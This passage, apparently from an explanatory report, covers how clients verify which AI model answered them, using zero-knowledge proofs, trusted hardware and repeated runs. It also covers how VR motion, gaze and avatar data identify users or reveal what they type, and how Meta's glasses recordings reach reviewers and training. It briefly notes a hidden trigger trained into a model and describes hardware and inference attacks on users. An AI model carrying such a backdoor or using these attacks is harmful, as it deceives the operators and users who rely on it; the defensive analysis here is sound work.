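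1. The operator publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights. Different weights would not match it.
2. The operator expresses the model as arithmetic constraints, which are equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. A matrix multiplication becomes many multiplications and additions. For functions that are awkward to write this way, a table lists every valid pair of input and output.
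3. The operator runs the model on the client's input and keeps every intermediate value.
4. The operator computes a proof that these values satisfy all the constraints and that the weights match the commitment.
5. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the input it sent and the output it received.

Checking takes less computation than repeating the work because of methods such as sumcheck, which tests a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the operator claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 18, when the true total is 17. The first two numbers add up to 8 and the last two to 9, and the line 8 + X gives these subtotals at X = 0 and X = 1. To support the false total, the operator has to present a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18, such as 8 + 2X.

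The client then picks a random X, say 5, where the true line gives 13 and the false one gives 18. Combining the two pairs in the same proportions gives −2 and 15, so the operator must now defend the claim that these add up to 18. Each round halves the list like this until one number is left, which the client checks against the commitment. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a cheating operator avoids detection only if the client happens to pick the crossing point. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these random values from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, which makes that practically impossible. The client does not need to take part, because the operator can derive the random values from a hash of everything in the proof so far.

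AI models normally compute with rounded decimals, but the constraints require exact whole numbers. The operator therefore has to convert the model, which changes its behaviour slightly. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original at 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Song objects that such a proof covers a substitute rather than the model customers normally use. This objection doesn't apply if the operator serves the converted model to everyone, but then anyone who tested the original has to test the converted model too.

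The proof hides the weights from the client, but it does not hide the client's input from the operator, who needs the technician's camera image to run the model. Some systems do not hide the weights either. Solberg estimates that *Sable* would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs, so *Sable* suits models whose weights are already public.

### Proving times and a headset's patience

Proofs have become much faster. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single H100 data-centre graphics processor.

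That speed applies to 24 requests processed together, which take about 221 to 226 seconds, as Razzaq reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). A single request runs at 17.41 tokens a second, so 1,024 tokens take nearly a minute. Solberg notes that, by default, each proof confirms only the one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a finished reply, but applies a looser criterion.

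The table also includes figures for small image-recognition models from *Bionetta* (2025) and for zkLLM, an earlier system, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The figures come from different machines, so they allow only order-of-magnitude comparisons, not a ranking.

| System and model | Work proved | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
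|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bionetta, ResNet18 | One inference | 14.1 s | 0.88 KB | 0.015 s |
| Bionetta, MobileNetV2 | One inference | 24.5 s | 0.88 KB | 0.018 s |
| zkLLM, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | One inference | 388 s | 183 KB | 2.4 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221–226 s | 18.8 MB each | 17 s each |

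Even the fastest proof in the table takes more than 400 times as long as the 33 milliseconds a headset has for each frame. Before that proof was ready, the tip of the robot arm, moving at half a metre a second, would travel seven metres. The client could check Bionetta's proofs within a single frame, so the delay comes from making them. *Sable* also adds a download delay, since its 141 megabytes take about 11 seconds to download at 100 megabits a second.

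Proving the model's run on a short question such as "Is the gripper closed?" takes more time per word than proving its run on a somewhat longer one. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a run of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, on 16 tokens took 104 seconds. That is about nine tokens a minute, while Xia and colleagues list a peak of 174 a minute for the same proving software and size of model. Differences in hardware and settings may explain part of the gap, but much of the proving time is evidently fixed, since going from 4 to 32 tokens increased it only about 1.8-fold.

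The fastest figure that Xia and colleagues list for a large language model is 53 tokens a second, for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100, and it comes from a blog post by the company Attestable. At that speed a proof might follow an assistant's spoken answer within a few seconds, but it would still be much too slow for hand tracking. In *Privacy Computing Meets Metaverse*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) recommend zero-knowledge proofs for metaverse applications and also count low latency among the defining features of a metaverse, but the two remain incompatible for live control of a machine.

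### Letting the processor vouch for the software

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's owner and can attest which program it is running. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that the operator's system software can't read it. It also computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key stored in the chip and certified by the chip's maker. The client checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the expected software before sending its data, encrypted so that only the protected program can read it.

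Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast because the model runs as usual. It can also hide the camera image from the operator, which a zero-knowledge proof from the operator cannot do. But the hash has to cover the weights too, or the protected program has to check them. Otherwise the operator could load the genuine software with a cheaper model.

The client still has to trust AMD and whoever hosts the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, assumes that AMD manufactures its chips honestly, keeps its root keys safe and writes good firmware, and that the host does not carry out invasive physical attacks. Attestation establishes which code the processor loaded, but that code may still contain mistakes.

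Since 2025, researchers have shown how much depends on the assumption about physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device inserted between a memory module and its slot. Both exploit the processor always encrypting the same data at the same address in the same way. TEE.fail records the encrypted data on its way to memory and infers secrets from repeated values. Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites a third attack through the memory connection, WireTap, which targets the server version of Intel's SGX.

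According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies attestations on Intel's TDX. Someone with this key could make an unprotected server pass for a protected one. The same paper also presents a software attack that needs no extra hardware and extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, one generation of AMD's server processors.

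AMD has responded with mitigations for some of the memory attacks. The underlying cause is harder to remove because, as *TEE Anchor* explains, that requires changing the encryption circuits inside the processor. Existing servers can't be fixed this way with an update.

*TEE Anchor* considers guarded data centres better protected, since an attacker has to reach the machine. Guards help against intruders, but they are less reassuring if the client suspects the company that owns the data centre. The risk is lower when the model's operator rents the server from a separate cloud company that gains nothing from the fraud. The technology is a poor choice for an edge server in an unlocked room at the plant, because anyone who services the machines could insert such a device.

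### Repeating the work

In the third approach, a second server runs the same model on the same input, and someone compares the results. This requires no new mathematics or special hardware. If the two operators disagree, a referee can look for the first step where their calculations differ and recompute only that step. Xia and colleagues note that this works as long as one of the operators is honest. The two servers can work at the same time, so the client waits only for the slower one, although the total bill doubles. Proof-of-Consistency, the voting protocol for edge devices, is slower because the devices repeat the work after receiving a proposed result.

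Spot checks reduce the computation needed for checking. Suppose the plant's owner has a random 5% of the part positions recomputed. Each altered position has a 95% chance of escaping detection, so the chance that 50 altered positions all escape is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With 90 altered positions, it is about 1%. Spot checks therefore work well against an operator who cheats routinely to save money, but a saboteur who needs only one false position to crash the arm still escapes detection 95% of the time.

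The operator must also deliver the results, or at least commit to them, before learning which ones the owner will check. Otherwise, the operator could run the promised model only on the inputs that will be checked and use a model that needs less computation for the rest.

Spot checks can also cover parts of the computation behind a single answer. Song's system has the operator commit to the whole computation and then prove only randomly chosen blocks of it, without converting the model to whole numbers. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, k checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. If half of it is bad, ten checks would catch it with 99.9% probability.

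But a dishonest operator can also start over with a slightly different commitment until the random choice works in their favour. To allow for 2⁶⁴ such attempts, Song uses 105 checks in each of three groups, because 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ is still less than one in a trillion. The default settings accept an answer in which just under half of the computation is bad. Lowering this limit to a tenth requires 2,073 checks instead of 315, and the proof takes about 6.6 times the resources. The default settings can catch an operator who swaps the whole model, but could miss a small change to a single part position.

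*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives up more certainty for speed. The operator commits to all the intermediate values of a run and reveals only those along one path through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check took about 12. Those times would be fast enough for a headset, but the proof is 3.4 megabytes, too large to send with every frame. The proof also reveals the weights along the path.

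### Why honest machines disagree

Comparing two runs is hard because two machines can both run the model as promised and still get different results. Computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and still has 100. A second three-digit machine that adds the two small numbers first gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

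Graphics processors split large sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of processor, the number of processors and how many requests they handle at once. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that a language model's answers can therefore differ even with the same weights, question and software. The numerical difference is usually tiny, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

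One remedy is to fix the order of the additions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* does this for the models' matrix multiplications and gets bit-identical results on three generations of NVIDIA processors. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast, variable calculation but checks the words it produces against a fixed-order calculation and goes back to any point where they differ. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) leaves the server unchanged. A checker with enough information about the original run can reproduce its rounding errors exactly, even on another type of NVIDIA processor, so the errors serve as evidence of which software and hardware the operator used.

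Another remedy is to tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares each token with the one that a trusted copy of the model produces using the same random numbers. Within 300 tokens, this method could distinguish a model stored at 4-bit precision from the promised one almost perfectly. As Song points out, such methods need the weights, the full text of the request and the random numbers, which customers of a closed model do not have.

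A tolerance also lets a dishonest operator alter results undetected, as long as the changes stay within it. If the checker accepts part positions that are off by up to a millimetre, the operator can shift every position by almost that much. Such an error may be harmless when picking up a screw but unacceptable when placing a computer chip.

### Which check suits which job

| Approach | Whom or what the client trusts | What it hides | What it establishes |
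|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking software | The weights from the client, but not the input from the operator | The committed model gave this output for this input |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker, its firmware and whoever can reach the machine | The input from the operator and the weights from the client | A genuine chip loaded this software |
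| Replication and spot checks | At least one honest party who repeats the work | Nothing from that party, who needs the weights and the input | The repeated runs gave the same result |

None of them shows that the sensor input was true or that the answer was correct. If someone trained a hidden trigger into the model before the operator committed to it, the operator can still produce a valid proof that the arm dropped the screw as the model directed. A commitment is useful only if the client knows whose model it covers and whether anyone has tested that model. Constantin mentions that FlashProve could let independent evaluators confirm that the model they test is the one customers get.

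The checking software in the table's first row also calls for some caution. Anthropic's team used a computer to prove FlashProve's protocol correct, but the prover has no such proof. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match perfectly. In June, before FlashProve appeared, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) judged proofs for language models to be early-stage infrastructure, and Anthropic still calls its work "intermediate progress".

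Proofs are most practical today for auditing inferences afterwards. A camera model that looks at ten images a second makes 36,000 inferences an hour. If each proof takes 14.1 seconds, as for ResNet18, proving them all would take 141 machines, while proving a random 5% would need about seven. For language models, Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. The audit comes too late to stop the arm, but an operator who could lose the contract has good reason not to cheat. The camera images must also be kept until the audit is over, so a thief could steal more of them.

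Proofs also suit rare decisions that can wait a minute or two, such as whether to release a part after an AI model has inspected its weld. The live loop has to rely instead on a trusted execution environment or a second server, and on the controller's own limits on speed and reach.

With small models, the roles can be reversed, and the headset can prove to the plant that it ran a model correctly. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) makes proofs on devices without special hardware, and *Bionetta* needed less than two gigabytes of memory for either model in the table. When the technician signs in, the headset could run a face-recognition model and send the plant the result and a proof, but not the picture. A wait of 14 to 25 seconds would be tolerable once a day, though not for every gesture. The camera would also have to sign the picture, because otherwise an impostor could run the right model on an old photograph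 of the technician.

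## What motion, gaze and avatars reveal about their users

Even if the robot-arm system never captures the technician's face, it receives a detailed record of how the technician moves. A typical VR headset measures the position and orientation of the head and both hands 60 to 144 times a second. Someone with these measurements may be able to identify the technician, infer traits such as height or age, and work out what the technician is doing, down to the keys pressed on a virtual keyboard.

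The application cannot work without motion data. The headset needs the position of the technician's head to draw the scene from the right viewpoint, the robot arm follows the technician's hand, and colleagues' devices need both head and hand positions to animate the avatar. But head position also reveals the technician's height, and hand movements reveal some of their habits and which keys they press on a virtual keyboard, even if they use a false name and a different avatar.

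Attackers can get movement data without breaking into anything, according to *SoK*, a review of 134 papers by Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026). The headset's maker, apps and other users all receive this data in normal use, and some players publish recordings that anyone can download. Of the 62 papers in the review that describe attacks, 49 deal with recognising people, 8 with demographic traits and 8 with health.

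### Recognising people by how they move

The largest experiment used Beat Saber, a VR game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. Players who join the online leaderboard BeatLeader upload a recording of each performance, which other members can watch. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) obtained 2.7 million of these recordings from 55,541 players for *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*. They trained a classifier on five minutes of movement per player and tested it on other sessions, almost always from other days. It identified the right player 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of movement and 73.20% of the time from ten seconds. A random guess would be right about 0.0018% of the time.

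The classifier processes one block at a time. The head and each hand have three numbers for position and four for orientation, which makes 21 streams of numbers. The software computes each stream's minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation over the second before the player hits the block and again over the second after, which gives 105 features for each second. Another 22 features, which bring the total to 232, describe the block and the cut, such as the block's position and the speed of the saber, so the classifier can compare how different players respond to the same thing.

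A program called LightGBM then builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. One model for all the players would have needed nearly four terabytes of memory, so Nair and colleagues divided the players among ten models. Each model always returns a player from its own group, even if the right player is in another, but the model whose group includes the right player usually assigns the highest probability. A second set of ten models divides the players differently, and the software in effect multiplies the two sets' probabilities. A player given probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.30, while one given 0.7 and 0.1 scores only 0.07. Further models compare players whom the first twenty tend to confuse. One set of ten models identified the right player about 90% of the time, and the full system did so 94% of the time.

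Body size helps identify users. The two most useful features measure how high the headset rises, and the next six reflect arm length. These eight provide about 12 bits of information, enough to tell some 4,000 people apart, but singling out one person in 55,541 takes nearly 16 bits. Overall, movement supplied 74% of the information the model used, body size 23%, and details of the block 3%.

Practice made people easier to recognise. The classifier identified more than 99.5% of the players with at least 100 recordings, probably because their movements had become more regular. A technician who services the same arm every day may become recognisable in the same way.

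The experiment matches a new recording to an earlier one, so an attacker would learn a name only by already having a recording labelled with it. The right person was always on the list of candidates, whereas a real attacker would have to notice when the target was missing. Matching can do harm even without a name. Ibragimov and colleagues describe an attacker who has one leaked password, uses movement to find the owner's other accounts, and tries the password there.

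### Other activities, days and devices

Beat Saber players are easier for an attacker to identify because thousands of them swing at the same blocks. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to other applications. In a smaller group, however, the attacker hardly needs the details of the blocks. Features of head and hand movement alone were enough to identify 96.6% of 500 players.

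Other researchers have tried different activities with fewer people. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists these results among others. The chance of a correct random guess is added for comparison.

| Activity | People | Identified correctly | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a robot remotely | 30 | 95% | 3.3% |
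| First-person shooting game | 63 | 98% | 1.6% |
| Virtual classroom | 232 | 70% | 0.4% |
| Watching 360-degree videos | 511 | 95% | 0.2% |

The robot experiment comes closest to the technician's work, but height and reach may be enough to tell 30 people apart. The video experiment recorded all of each person's sessions on one day, which makes recognition easier. The lower figure for the classroom comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023). *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) points out that people move differently from one session to the next because they learn, get tired or their surroundings change.

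Jarin, Duan and colleagues (2023) provide the best test of the objection that Beat Saber is a special case. In *BehaVR*, they recorded people using 20 commercial apps on a Quest Pro headset, from flight simulators to social spaces, and tested classifiers on apps that were not in the training data. The classifiers identified 70 to 100% of users in a new app similar to those in the training data, but only 5 to 40% in a different kind of app. The dataset contains about 400 recordings. If each person used each app once, about 20 people took part and a random guess would be right 5% of the time, so the worst result would be no better than chance.

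Someone with recordings of the technician at work could therefore probably recognise them in a similar remote-control job, but not reliably in a dance game. There is less evidence about whether changing headsets would prevent recognition. The Beat Saber players used more than 20 types of device, but most presumably kept to one, so differences in tracking between devices may have helped the classifier tell people apart.

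*Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) studies 30 players, combining their movements with features of their headsets' network traffic to identify them. It warns that someone who intercepts the traffic could also use it to identify the players.

Recognition also has a benign use, since a headset could check that its wearer is its owner. *A Large-Scale Study* explains that this is easier than identifying strangers from whatever they happen to do, because a person who wants to log in will perform a movement the designer has chosen, such as throwing a ball.

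### Height, age and health

An attacker can infer a trait such as age with the same features and learning method used to identify users, changing only the labels in the training data from names to ages. Some traits hardly require a model. A headset sits at eye level, so adding roughly ten centimetres to its height above the floor gives a standing user's height, and the distance between outstretched hands gives the arm span.

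For other traits, an accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. Nair and colleagues' Beat Saber paper cites two older experiments that tracked more points on the body than a headset does. One from 2005 identified people's gender with 79% accuracy, and one from 2016, with eight participants, distinguished children from adults with 66% accuracy. If the two groups are equally large, random guessing is right half the time, so a method with 66% accuracy makes 34 errors in 100 instead of 50. But if 90% of a game's players are men, always guessing "man" is right 90% of the time, which is more accurate than a method that is right 79% of the time.

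The masking paper by Nair and colleagues describes two VR experiments. One inferred the gender and age of about 35 people from their eye, head and hand movements. The other inferred more than 40 attributes of 1,006 people, including background, habits and health, from head and hand movements alone. The sizes of the individual effects matter more than the number of attributes, because a test with a 5% false-positive rate would find about two links by chance among 40 attributes unrelated to movement.

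Ibragimov and colleagues also cite work on vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, some of it based on a headset's motion sensors. A malicious app can collect more information than one that only records the user, because its developer can choose the user's tasks. The app might place a virtual button just out of reach to measure the user's arm length, or show small print on a wall to test their eyesight.

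Preventing an app from recognising users does not necessarily protect their traits. Many people are 1.80 metres tall, so an app can know a user's height exactly without knowing who the user is. Only seven of the 62 attack papers cover more than one kind of disclosure, and none covers all five kinds that Ibragimov and colleagues distinguish.

### Reading what someone types

Users of Apple's Vision Pro headset can type by looking at a key on a virtual keyboard and pinching two fingers. Apple regards gaze as sensitive and tells apps only what the user selected. But in a video call the user appears as a Persona, a lifelike animated image of their face. In 2024, the Persona's eyes moved with the user's eyes even during typing.

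In *GAZEploit*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) recovered typed text from video of the Persona. Their software estimates gaze direction and how far the eyes are open in each frame, and a neural network uses these estimates to detect when the user is typing. During typing, a quick eye movement followed by a steady gaze suggests a key press. The software then projects the gaze onto a keyboard and ranks the likely keys. It found 97% of the key presses, although about one in seven of its detections was false.

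The experiments involved 30 people. The following results come from 23 of them, who did ordinary tasks during a recorded Zoom meeting.

| Text | Right key on the first guess | Right key within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
| Passcodes | 59.1% | 73.0% |

The paper's main accuracy figure of over 80% allows five guesses for each key, and accuracy is lower for passwords and passcodes even with five guesses. Messages are easier to infer because a dictionary can rule out most combinations of letters.

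For an eight-character password of letters and digits, five candidates per key leave 390,625 combinations instead of about 218 trillion. The password is among them only if all eight keys are among their candidates. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.77⁸, or about 12%, and for twelve characters it is about 4%. The attack guessed 8.3% of the six-digit passcodes at the first attempt, compared with one in a million for a random guess, and 25% within 32 attempts.

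Apple fixed the problem in visionOS 1.3, released on 29 July 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Apple Vision Pro Vulnerability Exposed Virtual Keyboard Inputs to Attackers*. The system now suspends the Persona while the virtual keyboard is active, according to *CVE-2024-40865* (2024) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. The fix is simple and thorough for typing, but at other times the Persona's eyes presumably still show roughly where the user is looking.

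An avatar's hand movements can also reveal what its user types. In *Can Virtual Reality Protect Users from Keystroke Inference Attacks?* (2023), the attacker is another user in the same virtual space who records these movements. A review, *Beyond the Headset* (2026), reports that this kind of attack recovered 86 to 98% of the keys typed by 13 of 15 people.

*Remote Keylogging Attacks in Multi-user VR Applications* (2024) inferred what users typed from the network packets that carry their avatars' movements, rather than from the picture. In the social app Rec Room, it recovered typed secrets with 97.62% accuracy on the first guess. Encrypting the packets in transit does not stop an attacker who is one of the other users, because their devices need the movement data to draw the avatar.

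Hiding the avatar does not protect a user from someone filming in the same room. People tend to turn their heads slightly towards what they look at, and Heo, Lee and Kim (2026), in *GAZEleak*, used this to infer six-digit passcodes from ordinary video of the wearer. The wearer pinches to enter each digit, so the six visible pinches divide the video into five head movements, each from one key to the next. Software matches each movement to a distance and direction on the keypad, then ranks all one million possible codes. The movements do not reveal the starting key, so several codes can fit the same path.

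The correct code was among the first ten guesses for 10 of 18 codes, and the Vision Pro allows up to ten failed attempts. The software had no labelled recordings of the victim to learn from. The attack found all of one person's codes and none of another's. Even for the second person, the correct code had a median rank of 12,786, compared with about 500,000 in a random order. The three people filmed were the researchers, who knew what the experiment was for. Other people might move differently, and three people are too few to estimate how many users are at risk.

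*VRSafe* (2026) presents a virtual keyboard that makes passwords harder to infer and detects attempts to log in with an inferred password. Its method uses extra "ghost" characters, and the researchers had to discard three recordings because the participant mistook these characters for a bug. *VRSafe* leaves text typed through avatars to future work. Meanwhile, platforms could copy Apple by freezing an avatar's hands and eyes whenever a keyboard is open.

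### Noise with a guarantee

Freezing an avatar is practical for a few seconds of typing, but colleagues need to see it move the rest of the time. Another option is to alter the data slightly before anyone else receives them. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what the altered data can reveal. Alkaeed, Qayyum and Qadir (2023), in *Privacy Preservation in Artificial Intelligence and Extended Reality (AI-XR) Metaverses*, discuss it as one of the main technical defences for metaverse applications.

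Let M be a method that adds randomness to data. It satisfies differential privacy with the parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 148 when ε is 5, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

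If a headset protects one user's height, the dataset is that single height, and D and D′ are any two heights the user might have. Suppose these range from 1.50 to 2.00 metres, a span of 50 centimetres. The standard method adds Laplace noise, in which an error z has a probability density proportional to e^(−|z|/b). The scale b, which is also the average size of the error, must be the span divided by ε, so it is 50 centimetres when ε is 1 and 10 centimetres when ε is 5.

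Suppose an observer sees a reported height of 1.80 metres and wonders whether the user is really 1.80 or 1.60 metres tall. When ε is 5, this report is e^(20/10), or about 7.4, times as probable if the true height is 1.80 metres as it is if the true height is 1.60. When ε is 1, it is only about 1.5 times as probable, so the observer learns little, but the avatar's height is wrong by half a metre on average.

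The headset must also keep the same noise throughout a session. If it drew new noise for every frame, an attacker could average thousands of frames and recover the true height within minutes. Averaging also works across sessions, though more slowly, if the attacker knows the sessions belong to one account. The average of 25 sessions with an ε of 1 is about as precise as a single report with an ε of 5.

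### MetaGuard and learned masking

The MetaGuard system applies this idea to VR. According to the masking paper, it adds Laplace noise to measurements such as height and arm span, and bounds the noise to limit extreme values. The guarantee covers only the measurements that receive noise. The way a person swings an arm remains largely unchanged, and in the Beat Saber experiment movement carried far more information than body size.

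Vivek Nair helped design MetaGuard and later helped defeat it. The masking paper introduces a neural network that takes 30 seconds of movement, summarises each second, and combines the 30 summaries. The earlier classifier used fixed summaries such as the mean, while this network learns which summaries are most useful. It identified more than 90% of 500 people across sessions, even when existing defences had altered their movements.

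Simpler defences have a mixed record. In earlier studies, sending only the rotation of joints reduced identifiability by 75%, and sending velocities instead of positions reduced identification accuracy by 57%. But another team found that velocities and accelerations relative to the body make identification more accurate. Removing information that one classifier relies on may make another classifier more accurate.

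Nair and colleagues propose deep motion masking, in which a neural network alters the movement itself as it happens. They compare it to a voice changer, which disguises the speaker but keeps the words. In tests on the movements of 1,000 users, masking improved anonymity at least 20-fold over earlier methods. If that means the identification rate fell to a twentieth of 90%, up to 4.5% of users would still be recognised. A random guess among 500 people would be right 0.2% of the time, so masking may still leave some identifying information.

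Any such defence has to work frame by frame, because a delay of a fraction of a second can make the user feel sick, while an attacker can spend hours analysing a recording of the whole session. By the paper's measure, in a study with 182 participants, masked movement was nearly three times as hard to tell from unaltered movement as movement altered by earlier methods. Simulations suggested that masking has little effect on how people appear to handle virtual objects.

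A robot arm tolerates less error than a virtual object. An average error of 10 centimetres, as in the height example, is about the size of the 9-centimetre displacement in *False Reality* that could ruin a weld. The arm's controller therefore needs the technician's true hand position, and the system can mask only the copy sent to colleagues. They might then see the avatar's hand slightly beside the gripper it is supposed to be moving. Whoever runs the controller still receives the unmasked movement.

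Masking also has to withstand attackers who know about it and train their classifiers on masked recordings. Ibragimov and colleagues find that attackers who know about a defence consistently do better, yet 26 of the 50 defence papers in their review test only attackers who don't. The masking work considers attackers who train on altered data, but its encouraging results come from the team that designed the method. MetaGuard also seemed effective until someone trained a better model on more data.

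### Withholding gaze from apps

Apple avoids the trade-off between privacy and precision by keeping gaze data from apps. The operating system works out which button the user is looking at and tells the app only which one was chosen, so pointing stays exact and no noise is needed. The Quest Pro instead asks for the user's permission before an app can read eye or face data. Permissions can fail when other software connects the headset to the app. In Jarin and colleagues' set-up, games ran on a PC, and once the program connecting the headset to the PC had permission, none of the 20 apps had to ask for it.

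Withholding gaze data does little to prevent users from being identified, because apps still need the position of the head, and an attacker can use body movement or facial expression instead. Jarin and colleagues found that these identify people better than gaze does, with up to 90% accuracy from about 20 seconds of data, compared with up to 85% from about 50 seconds for gaze.

The benefit is greater for typing and other tasks that depend on exactly where someone looks, but head movement can partly replace gaze there too. Heo and colleagues mention an earlier attack, TyPose, which inferred typing from the head movements a headset reports to apps. Blocking one route is also not enough, because with Apple's Persona, apps had no access to the gaze data but anyone on the call could see the avatar's eyes.

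Withholding gaze data or masking measurements does not restrict the headset's maker, whose software handles the original measurements and may keep them to train models. Only changing what the sensors can record could restrict the maker, for example with shoes that alter the user's walk or a cover over the eye cameras. Three of the 50 papers on defences study this approach. A technician who covered the eye cameras could not control the headset by gaze, and one who disguised every hand movement would struggle to steer the arm.

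## How models trained on private user data leak it

The technician's voice and hand movements can pass through several companies' computers before they become training data. Private data can therefore leak from those computers or from the trained model, which can retain some of the information in the recordings even after everyone has deleted them.

In a breach, someone copies the stored recordings, perhaps with a stolen password. Encrypting the recordings or deleting them early prevents this. In model leakage, the attacker infers something about the recordings without accessing them, by querying the model trained on them or inspecting its weights. Deleting the recordings after training doesn't help, because the model stays the same. Model leakage usually reveals much less than a breach, but a company may install the same model on millions of headsets, where anyone can examine it.

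### From the camera to the training set

Most of what the public knows about how companies handle such recordings concerns Meta's AI glasses. If the fitter on the plant floor wears a pair and asks what a warning label means, the glasses take a picture and send it to Meta's servers, where a model works out the answer. The picture does not appear among the fitter's own photos. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* reports that Meta then stores the picture and that outside contractors review and label such pictures to train its AI. A contractor in another country may therefore see the fitter's picture before it is used to train a new model. UploadVR reports that contractors also rate some of the answers for usefulness and accuracy.

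The table shows the different routes that other recordings take. It draws on Engadget's account, Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) and, for a setting Meta introduced this September, The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026).

| Recording | What Meta keeps | Who else may see or hear it | What the wearer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo or video | Nothing, or a copy for 30 days if cloud storage is on | Nobody, unless the wearer shares it | Leave cloud storage off |
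| Picture taken for a question to Meta AI | The picture | Contractors who review and label it | Turn off storage of future pictures |
| Voice command | Sound and transcript, for up to a year | Trained reviewers, who hear it at an altered pitch | Delete it; in the EU, also turn off storage |
| Speech recorded by mistake | Sound and transcript, until at most 90 days after Meta detects the mistake | The same reviewers | Delete it sooner |

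Meta says it does not train its AI on ordinary photos and videos, even those in cloud storage. It decides case by case how long it needs to keep other data from the glasses and their app.

In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that reviewers in Kenya had seen private recordings from Meta's smart glasses. *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) lists people undressing or using the toilet, credit card numbers, and a partner filmed from a bedside table. Gioino says the wearers opted into sharing data for training, while Engadget treats storage and review as a consequence of using the camera with Meta AI, but in either case the filmed partner had no choice.

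A class action followed in March. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that the plaintiffs extended it to bystanders on 31 August. Meta says it filters the data to help remove identifying information, but the plaintiffs alleged in their original complaint that some workers still saw identifiable faces. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Both sides agree that people look at some of the pictures, but they disagree about how well the filter works and whether Meta told its customers enough.

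Bell (2026) reported in September, in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*, that wearers could opt out. With the new setting off, Meta does not store the pictures, show them to reviewers or train on them. According to The News International, the setting applies only to future pictures. It does not cover voice recordings or metadata, which includes AI-written descriptions of pictures. A description of someone reading a letter from a cancer clinic may reveal as much as the picture.

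Quest headsets raise the same issue. If storage of voice recordings for product improvement is on, trained reviewers may review the recordings, and Meta uses them to train its products. If the technician talks to the assistant while a colleague discusses a customer's design nearby, the recording may include the colleague's words too.

Bystanders can hardly use any of these settings. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) cites a survey by the German organisation HateAid in which 61% of adults did not recognise the glasses' light as a recording signal. EU governments want to drop a proposed unconditional right to object to AI training on personal data. People could still object under the existing rules, but a company could sometimes continue anyway. Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court on 26 November to stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people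 in the Netherlands, and expect a ruling by 24 December.

### What Private Processing protects

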